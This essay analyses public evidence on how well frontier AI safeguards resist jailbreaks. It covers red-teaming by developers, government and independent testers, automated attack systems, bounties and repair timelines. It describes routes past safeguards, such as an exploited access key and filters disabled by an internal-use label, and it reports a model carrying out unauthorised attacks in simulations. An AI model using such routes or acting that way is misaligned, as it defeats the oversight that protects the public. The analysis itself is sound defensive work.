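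OpenAI also tests how well the model alone resists jailbreaks, without the other safeguards. The attacker can probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, and OpenAI reports the worst result across several attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, did about as well as GPT-5.5, so any improvement in the whole system came mostly from the other safeguards. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive".

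OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol, including over longer tasks. It bases this on offline tests and on internal and external attacks. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, the model itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to let the company adjust the model's behaviour for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The nearest comparison for biology is SecureBio's, in which Astra also refused more of the requests it should have refused.

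### The newest Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help even well-resourced attackers, whereas the case for Opus 4 had concerned people with basic technical training. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so its safeguards are the only barrier to the public using those abilities.

Anthropic responded by blocking much more. At launch, it said that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering the flagged requests. Blocking almost all of biology probably makes a safeguard harder to beat, because an attacker has to hide the subject of a question as well as its purpose. It also makes the figures from 2025 a poor guide to Fable 5, because those safeguards tried to block only the dangerous part of the field.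 When Anthropic narrowed the block in August, it moved Fable 5 some way back towards the harder task of separating dangerous biology from the rest.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The system card has a section on attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards, but its table of contents lists no equivalent for biology. Anthropic's statement there that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak refers to cybersecurity. Anthropic also found that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did, so the safeguards may have had more to block. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the November models, describes Fable's biology safeguards as "strong" and gives them as part of the reason Anthropic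 can offer the model to everyone.

The most informative recent figures on biology come from the October update to Anthropic's list of safety goals. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The system attempted the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

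Anthropic presents this as a success for its testing, and it is one. It also weakens the earlier evidence, because it means that months of paid human effort had missed better attacks on almost every question. The comparison doesn't show how good those attacks were. If the best human submission on a question was poor, the automated system could beat it and still extract little of use. The best attack may also have differed from question to question, in which case beating the human submissions 23 times doesn't amount to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic plans to publish more, and the absolute scores would be the most useful part.

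### What can a failed search show?

When testers search for universal jailbreaks and find none, the length of the search can be used to estimate a minimum for the average time needed to find one. Suppose testers like Anthropic's would find one every 1,000 hours on average. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would then be *e*^−3, or about 5%. So the first human study is good evidence that such testers would need more than 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak of the prototype, as Anthropic defined it. The second-generation guards may well be stronger, but their study was too short to show this, since its 1,700 hours support a minimum of only about 570 hours by the same reasoning.

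This calculation treats every tester's hour as equal, which the public challenge shows to be badly wrong. Four people out of 339 got all the answers, and a study without anyone like them could run for a very long time and find nothing. Adding hours from average testers does little to fix that. Who does the testing matters more than how many hours they spend. According to the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report indicates that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

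The limit also applies only to the methods the testers used. Testers in the early studies searched mostly by hand, and by autumn 2026 an automated system could do better within two days. The claim that a jailbreak takes 50 hours of skilled work therefore applies only to 2025. An outside attacker would be at some disadvantage compared with Anthropic's own system, since many automated attempts from one account ought to attract attention, and Anthropic can presumably test its safeguards without being banned. But the argument then depends on monitoring and bans, and developers have published far less evidence about those than about blocking.

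Red teaming does not measure every way that safeguards can fail. Thezvi explains that the 133 million contractor exchanges reported by The Next Web ran without biological filters because of an "internal use" label. In a separate incident in the same risk report, a few contractors used an exploit to get an access key that let them talk to Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low. Neither incident required defeating a classifier, so a perfect score in every test described above would not have prevented either. Thezvi remarks that if someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, there is a good chance they would have gone around them rather than defeated them.

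## What have government and independent testers found?

In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it kept finding them in 2026. But some systems took much longer to break than others. Some took its experts ten minutes, and others took most of a working day. Interpreting these times also requires knowing how much help the developer gave the testers and which field the questions came from. The most detailed tests of biology safeguards took place in 2025, while most of the 2026 evidence concerns cybersecurity.

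AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, examining both dangerous abilities and safeguards. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests models both with developers and independently. SecureBio, which advised OpenAI and Anthropic on their threat models, measures how often models refuse dangerous biology requests.

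### Biology tests in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received: prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the private reasoning of the AI monitors that decide what to block. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts, and sometimes turned off individual safeguards so that AISI could probe the others. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to non-public tools and safeguard details.

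Over four rounds of testing, AISI reported attacks and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response. AISI found seven universal attacks that OpenAI could later reproduce on early versions of ChatGPT agent. AISI had started on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, and it used questions that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system with AISI for more testing.

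OpenAI did not break the total down by round, so it is hard to tell whether AISI was running out of successful attacks. Four in the first round, then two, one and none, would suggest that it was, while two in each of the first three rounds and one in the last would suggest that it could have kept finding them. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms while the testers were developing it.

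AISI filed more than a dozen reports. Some exposed mistakes in OpenAI's product setup that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and a better classifier would not have fixed those mistakes.

AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's safety training without making the model less capable. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting answers for all but one of them. That jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still working on a patch, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

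AISI couldn't check OpenAI's claim that it would have banned a real attacker who tried to develop such a jailbreak, because OpenAI had turned the bans off. OpenAI tested its enforcement separately by running two days of other red teamers' ChatGPT agent traffic through the normal process. The process queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is encouraging, but the red teamers presumably had little reason to hide their activity or spread it over several accounts.

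FAR.AI, which had less time than AISI, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three weaknesses that let attackers bypass some of the defenses but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undo much of the other protection. It still thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

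FAR.AI then spent 80 hours in one week testing GPT-5. It found one possible way past the monitoring, but the answers it produced were much worse, and it found no way to get good answers past every layer. AISI did find one. The two results are consistent because, by the same reasoning as for Anthropic's studies, a failed search of 80 hours rules out only average search times below about 27 hours. AISI also had months to work and could read the monitors' reasoning.

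A much larger group did worse than either. People using a public red-teaming platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts on GPT-5, and just under 1% of them (277) led to high-quality reports. OpenAI sorted these reports into six types of jailbreak and reviewed ten examples of each. It concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were grading mistakes. By that account, none of the reviewed examples was a real success against the full system, whereas AISI's small team found one.

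Less information is public about CAISI's results. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and says that CAISI evaluated GPT-5's safeguards, but the GPT-5 system card includes only AISI's findings on them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar arrangement, in which CAISI and AISI each evaluated several versions of Anthropic's system. Davies, of AISI, says that AISI found several attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and worked with the company to fix them. NIST credits CAISI's research and evaluations with security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

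In its best-documented result, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent in July 2025 that could let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The finding doesn't show how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, because the user is the victim of this attack, while the safeguards against weapons treat the user as the possible attacker.

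### How much longer experts need

AISI measures progress mainly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The first comparison below is from its trends report, and the other two are from Davies's talk.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
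| One model, on other harmful requests and on biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from different developers, on biology | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The fortyfold increase compares two different kinds of work, because the expert found and applied a public jailbreak on the earlier system but had to invent a new one for the later system. The increase shows that a developer had blocked the known jailbreaks, which is valuable because a novice is most likely to try those first. It doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak had become 40 times harder, because nobody measured how long that would have taken on the earlier system.

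A single time is also a poor estimate of the average. If experts find jailbreaks at random and at a steady rate, a jailbreak that took seven hours is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. Even 2 hours is 12 times as long as 10 minutes, so there was a real improvement, though its exact size is uncertain. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

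The time needed to jailbreak a model varies between fields nearly as much as it has changed over time. A model that takes five hours to jailbreak on biology may take ten minutes on other harmful requests, because developers often build safeguards for only one field. AISI adds that fields with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. Coverage is uneven even within a field, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

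More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defenses, which fits the gap between developers in the table.

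In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Like Anthropic's automated system, it makes the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak a less reliable guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do.

### Cybersecurity tests in 2026

In spring 2026 AISI tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. Digital Today reports that finding it took about six hours. OpenAI later changed the safeguards, but AISI did not verify the final fix. The jailbreak gave access to considerable abilities, since GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models AISI had tested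 on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks.

AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, released in July. AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, follow the monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, the kind of misuse OpenAI's threat model focuses on. They also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but wrote that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

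Other results in the same system card look much better. Four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month from 3 June looking for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. The best attack from OpenAI's automated search at first completed 10% of a set of cyber tasks with the safeguards on, and none after further fixes. But these results concern attacks that OpenAI already knew about. AISI's success in every round is better evidence about attacks OpenAI had not yet found, and it suggests there were many of them.

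OpenAI wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. The few hours AISI needed hardly meet that description, but AISI had information that an outsider would lack, and no one has published an estimate of how much it helped. If it made the testers ten times faster, a jailbreak that took AISI six hours would take an equally skilled outsider 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. That would deter casual attackers but probably wouldn't stop a well-funded criminal group unless OpenAI banned its accounts first. OpenAI could get a better estimate by asking a second expert team to attack the same version with ordinary access and account bans in force.

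OpenAI's account of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 covers only cybersecurity, so AISI's most detailed published findings on biology are still about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI has since released several stronger models and added new kinds of safeguards. The 2026 cyber results are a reason for a new biology test, but they can't replace one, because AISI has found large differences between fields on the same model.

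### The same attacks on four developers' models

In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI compared developers directly by trying 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-designed ones on four models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The test questions covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the questions in at least one field.

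| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed ones | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert-designed jailbreaks were universal on Grok 4.5. Each of these universal jailbreaks got answers to more than 15 in 20 questions in at least one field, while xAI's own limit for deployment was fewer than 1 in 20. This doesn't prove that xAI broke its rule, since the company may have used different questions and weaker attacks.

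The zeros for Claude and GPT are less conclusive than the large numbers for Grok and Gemini. If the 1,000 random jailbreaks were a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of possible combinations would work. But Timm and colleagues could have assembled more than 100 million combinations, so that limit still allows for 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert-designed set adds some reassurance, because experts were far better than chance at finding jailbreaks that worked on Grok and Gemini.

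FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. The results probably differ because the two groups used different methods. Timm and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, based mostly on public sources, and left out methods that adjust to the model's responses, including the automated one AISI had announced in February. AISI's experts could adjust their attacks during testing and had inside information. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum for one search method. At $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, although an outsider would probably need longer.

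Biology was again an exception. Experts had found ten jailbreaks that were universal for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse. The full report gives $58 as the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, whereas FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that got harmful information in every field tested. The cheapest field was cybersecurity, at $24.

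The low price of a jailbreak is most worrying when the model is dangerous. FAR.AI measured how easily the safeguards fail, but not how much a novice would gain from the answers. Google had judged an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, to be below all of Google's critical capability levels, and it might defend the newer one similarly. But FAR.AI is right that attackers can choose among models. If two models are about equally useful to an attacker, strong safeguards on one don't help much when the other costs $58 to break.

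### Models released in autumn 2026

There is much less public evidence from outside testers about the newest models. OpenAI says outsiders took part in its jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The most specific outside result on biology is still SecureBio's finding that Astra refuses dangerous requests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. SecureBio counted refusals request by request, so its figures don't show whether a single technique would get Astra to answer the requests it refused, or how long an expert would take to find one.

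On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That test examined the model's own conduct rather than its resistance to people trying to misuse it. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second trends report and no post devoted to how well the autumn models resist jailbreaks. The comparisons of expert time in the first trends report cover only models released by October 2025.

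### Measuring effort instead of passing or failing

AISI and FAR.AI have adopted developers' focus on universal jailbreaks, but for a different purpose. Developers have to decide whether their safeguards are good enough for release, while AISI mostly reports how hard the safeguards were to break. Since AISI has broken every system it tested, a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between them.

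AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still useful because they can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. On that view, the difference between ten minutes and seven hours matters even though both tests ended in a jailbreak. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

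FAR.AI reports the effort needed to jailbreak a model as a price, but it also sets a minimum standard. To meet it, a model must resist a specified range of readily available jailbreaks, using defenses that other developers already have in their products. FAR.AI says that a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing does not show a model is secure. This seems sensible, because the test is much better at exposing weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones.

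The main tests differ in almost every respect that affects the result. A dash means that the published account gives no detail.

| Test | Field | Access | Time or number of attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Biology | Policy text, monitors' reasoning, prototypes | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| FAR.AI on ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Biology | — | 40 hours | Three partial weaknesses |
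| AISI on GPT-5, 2025 | Biology | Policy text, monitors' reasoning, prototypes | — | One jailbreak past every layer |
| FAR.AI on GPT-5, 2025 | Biology | OpenAI's interface for developers | 80 hours | No good answers past every layer |
| AISI on GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | — | About 6 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| AISI on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Policy text, monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
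| FAR.AI on four developers' models, 2026 | Five fields | — | 1,500 jailbreaks | Hundreds on two models, none on two |

The choice of questions matters as much as access. OpenAI supplied the questions for AISI's tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.5. This is reasonable, because OpenAI's policy defines what the model must refuse and the questions may be sensitive. But a developer probably defends best against the dangers it thought to list, so a test built on that list may miss gaps elsewhere. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used a looser rule with its private testers than in its April 2026 bounty. It counted a private tester's attack as universal, at least at first, if it worked on "multiple examples", while the bounty required answers to all five questions.

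How much readers can learn about a test also depends on who writes up the results. AISI's post on its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic confirms that it had access but refers readers to the companies for the findings. AISI's trends report gives times directly but doesn't name the models in its main comparisons. OpenAI names the models but decides what to include. It has published some unflattering results, such as AISI's success in every round on GPT-5.6, but readers can't check what it left out, and AISI's list of posts includes no separate account of the GPT-5.6 test.

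Counting published jailbreaks is a bad way to compare companies. OpenAI appears in every row of the table largely because it gave outsiders access and published their findings. When FAR.AI tried the same attacks on all four developers' models, OpenAI's was one of the two that resisted them.

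## What happens when a universal jailbreak is found?

A model can still meet its developer's own standard after someone finds a universal jailbreak, as AISI's testers keep doing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it expected such jailbreaks to be public sometimes, and forecast that highly effective ones would be available on at most one day in five to ten. Its case for releasing the model depends on public jailbreaks being rare and short-lived, and therefore on how quickly the company notices and fixes them.

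### One day in five

Suppose each public universal jailbreak works for *R* days before the developer fixes it, and the next one appears *D* days after the fix. The share of days on which a jailbreak is available is then *R* / (*D* + *R*). For that share to be 20%, *D* must be four times *R*, and for it to be 10%, *D* must be nine times *R*. If *R* is 5 days, those gaps are 20 and 45 days.

| Days until fixed (*R*) | Gap needed for one day in five (*D*) | Gap needed for one day in ten (*D*) |
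|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | 120 | 270 |
| 60 | 240 | 540 |

Anthropic wrote that it could often fix a problem in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness might require new kinds of defense, which would take weeks to months. If each fix took five days, a new public jailbreak every 25 days would leave the company exposed one day in five, which is its full allowance. If each fix took two months, a new jailbreak every 300 days would use up the same allowance.

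Anthropic gave reasons for its forecast but no calculation. One reason was that fixes should make the gaps longer over time, because Sharma and colleagues had found that training a guard against some kinds of jailbreak also helped against kinds it had never seen. Another was that few people would have a motive to look for jailbreaks, since the guards blocked a small range of topics and legitimate users could apply for exemptions. This second reason was reasonable for Opus 4 but less true of Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026, when Anthropic blocked almost all of biology and gave many ordinary users a reason to look for a way around the guards.

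The forecast covers only the share of days when a jailbreak is usable, but the spacing of those days matters too. If a year's 73 days come in a single stretch, an attacker might complete most of a weapons project. If they come in five-day windows with 20-day gaps, someone who gets stuck in the laboratory at a random moment waits 8 days on average for the next window, and then has to find and learn a new jailbreak. Ten such setbacks would add about 80 days of waiting. If jailbreaks were usable only one day in ten, in five-day windows with 45-day gaps, ten setbacks would add about 200 days. The forecast would be more informative if the developer also estimated the longest time any one jailbreak would stay usable.

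### Why public jailbreaks come first

Using a public jailbreak is the easiest way for an attacker to get sustained help from a model. The other ways each require skill, money, a particular job or a successful theft, so fewer people can use them.

Anthropic at first thought attackers were unlikely to find a universal jailbreak on their own before bounty hunters did. By February 2026 it called this "plausible", though it added that fairly extensive testing had turned up only a limited number of universal jailbreaks. Many of these exploited some of the same weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak might also block some that nobody had reported.

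Anyone selling a universal jailbreak has to keep it from Anthropic, which means giving up the bounty and selling only to people who will also keep it secret. Buying one adds to the buyer's risk of getting caught. Sellers were advertising jailbreaks for Claude models on Telegram by mid-2026, but an advertisement doesn't show that a jailbreak works, least of all on biology.

An attacker might exploit an exemption from the guards by passing as a trusted customer or stealing a real customer's access key. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and that a few hundred other users had them. It also serves models without the guards to US government users with secret clearances, on isolated networks. Since November 2025 it has exempted individual employees of large organisations instead of everyone who works there. Anthropic expects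 to grant more exemptions over time, and in August it promised trusted access for professional biologists, whose work Fable 5 still mostly routes to a weaker model.

That count of exempt users left out a much larger group. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological filters were off until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. The company had not considered these platforms in its February risk assessment. It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

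Anthropic thinks most attackers would find it very hard to steal the model. But theft is the only route that a later fix can't close, because the company can't retrain the safeguards on a copy that someone else is running.

Ranking the public route first makes sense if the aim is to reduce the number of people who could misuse a model. It is a weaker guide to which attacker is most likely to succeed, because someone who can find a private jailbreak or infiltrate a vendor probably has other useful skills. Anthropic added another route in its February list but redacted its entire description, so outsiders can't tell where it belongs in the ranking.

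### From report to repair

Anthropic can learn of a jailbreak from a bounty program participant, an outside tester, its own monitoring or the threat-intelligence firms it pays to watch forums and black markets. Government testers get more help than most other testers. Anthropic gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores and was in daily contact with them at critical times.

A typical fix, pieced together from the safeguards report for Opus 4, then goes roughly like this:

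1. Staff decide how urgent the problem is. They consider whether the jailbreak is public, how broad it is, how good its answers are, what a fix would cost and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users.
2. A language model writes many variations on the reported jailbreak, so that the guard doesn't learn to recognise only one wording.
3. Anthropic trains a new classifier on these examples, which takes 30 to 40 minutes.
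4. It tests the new classifier for 1 to 2 hours.
5. It puts the classifier into its products, which can take days.

Training and testing take less than three hours, so most of a five-day fix would be spent understanding the report and releasing the new version. If a quick fix isn't enough, the company can add layers of defense or use larger, more expensive classifiers. The most drastic option is to withdraw the model, which Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 under government pressure.

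Anthropic tested the retraining method on about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming that Sharma and colleagues had organised. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 190 attempts per success instead of about 9, and each extra attempt would give the company another opportunity to notice.

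This shows that retraining works well against attacks similar to known ones. It is weaker evidence of how well retraining works once attackers adapt, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier. Someone attacking the new one would see what it blocked and try something else. Anthropic accepts that some attacks will bypass this kind of fix entirely.

The same retraining raised the share of biology questions wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%, or 36 more in every thousand. Ordinary users rarely ask such hard questions, so the change would affect everyday traffic less, but the researchers most affected have the best reasons to ask. The increase comes from training on thousands of attack prompts at once, so fixing a single jailbreak may cause a smaller one. A developer that makes many fixes still has to check that the small increases don't add up to a large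 one.

Retesting is easy to neglect when a release is close, and AISI did not verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. A developer may block the examples in the report but leave the underlying weakness in place, and this could go unnoticed without a retest by the people who broke the system.

### Did the forecast hold?

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it knew of no public universal jailbreak of its upgraded guards since their launch the previous May. The forecast would have allowed for about 27 to 55 days of exposure over those nine months.

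The evidence is good for jailbreaks that anyone can find with a web search, since a company looking for them should find them too. It is weaker for jailbreaks that circulate privately. Anthropic's threat intelligence vendors had found none of those either, but the company admitted that the vendors might have failed to get into the places where people trade jailbreaks.

All the jailbreaks that Anthropic knew of came from its bounty or from outside testers, who had agreed to report what they found. An attacker who finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it is more likely to show up in the company's own traffic, but Anthropic had decided to give less weight to offline monitoring. The company still investigates misuse, and its threat intelligence report (Anthropic, 2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people had abused its models. However, investigating known groups is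 a different task from estimating how often the safeguards fail.

Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the privately reported jailbreaks, but the fixes had taken longer than it hoped. The public version of the report doesn't give the repair times. If the fixes took 30 days, and fixes for public jailbreaks would have taken as long, the gaps between public jailbreaks would have to be at least 120 days to meet the forecast. Anthropic would presumably fix a public jailbreak faster, since it considers publicity when deciding how urgent a fix is. But a private jailbreak that stays open for a month could become public at any time during that month.

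Anthropic promised to return to the subject in its next risk report, which it published in August 2026. The Next Web's account of that report gives no repair times, and thezvi writes that the report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeats earlier reports. OpenAI's public record is mixed. It fixed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT agent within one business day, but it had not finished patching the jailbreak AISI found in GPT-5 when the system card came out.

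### Noticing can take longer than fixing

*R* includes the time before anyone at the company knows there is a problem. This time is short when the problem comes in through a bounty report, and the repair takes up most of *R*. In the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, most of *R* passed before the company knew about the problem, and the repair was quick.

According to The Next Web, when contractors got an access key to the unguarded Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them, so a repair ten times faster would have made almost no difference to the length of the exposure.

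For eleven months, no one noticed that the contractor platforms lacked filters, partly because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logs that reviewers would have used. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything people had typed during that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

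That is reassuring about what people did with the access, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were working. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat this as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such periods to be rare. The contractor gap doesn't contradict the forecast for public jailbreaks, because the public had no access to those platforms. For the 50,000 people who had access, the model was unguarded throughout the eleven months. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

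Automated attacks also make fast repairs more important. If outsiders had a red-teaming system as fast as Anthropic's and published a new universal jailbreak two days after every fix, Anthropic would have to fix each one within 12 hours to limit working jailbreaks to a fifth of the time, and within about five hours to limit them to a tenth. This case is deliberately harsh, since Anthropic's system didn't necessarily find universal jailbreaks and outsiders would probably lose accounts while searching for them. But retraining and testing already take less than three hours, so a developer that could release new classifiers faster might come close to those repair times.

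### What a jailbreak pays

Anthropic raised its top payment for a new universal jailbreak from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026. OpenAI pays up to $50,000. Anthropic's increase raises hourly pay from $520 to $900 for an expert who needs 50 hours, but only from about $28 to $49 for someone who can't be sure of winning.

More than 100 people a month were active in Anthropic's programme between May 2025 and February 2026. Approved participants get free access to a model if they agree to attack it only with the eight questions Anthropic supplies. Anthropic can watch and train on their attempts, so it learns even from participants who never win anything.

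In November 2026 Anthropic published details of its automated system, Anvil, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 covered in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). A bounty with many participants may still involve little work. In one bounty on the biological classifiers, testers spent a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks, or about 60 hours a week, equivalent to one and a half people working full-time. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

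These figures help to explain why Anvil beat the bounty hunters on 23 of 24 combinations of question and classifier. People in that bounty had found little or nothing on most of the questions, so their results were fairly easy to beat. The figures also weaken the argument that an attacker is unlikely to find a private jailbreak before everyone else does. That argument assumes that many people are searching all the time, but the effort was equivalent to only one and a half full-time testers. Anvil may support the argument better, provided that Anthropic runs it continually and fixes what it finds.

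In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming better than its bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those it could imitate through bounties, including state-backed teams. It expected to reach the goal by January 2027 and did so in October 2026. Finding more jailbreaks helps only if the company can also fix more of them.

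Bounties are also meant to outbid other buyers. Anthropic has its threat-intelligence firms look for signs that universal jailbreaks sell for more than it pays. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can each be broken for less than $300, so most criminals would probably not offer $45,000 for a Claude jailbreak. A buyer who needed abilities that only the best-guarded models have might pay far more, and a state could easily outbid any current bounty. Higher payments are therefore most useful for attracting skilled testers who would never have sold to criminals.

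### What outsiders can check

Testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join Anthropic's bounty. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounties also required one, covering prompts, answers and findings. The public therefore depends on the companies to disclose how many jailbreaks testers reported, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. In February, Anthropic wrote that most of the jailbreaks it knew of seemed to make the model's answers worse, but it based this on "limited testing" and redacted further details. The testers who found those jailbreaks are best placed to dispute this, but they have agreed not to discuss their findings.

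The companies have a strong reason for some of this secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak would create the kind of threat that Anthropic ranks first, and Anthropic says it redacts details for public safety. Even after a company fixes a jailbreak, a variation might work, or the same method might work on another company's model.

Under a long-standing compromise in software security, the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a set period. Anthropic follows this practice for flaws it finds in software. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company cut the period in November from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws, and to 45 for all others. Its February description of the jailbreak bounty mentions no date after which testers may publish, so Anthropic doesn't appear to set itself the kind of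 deadline it sets for other organisations.

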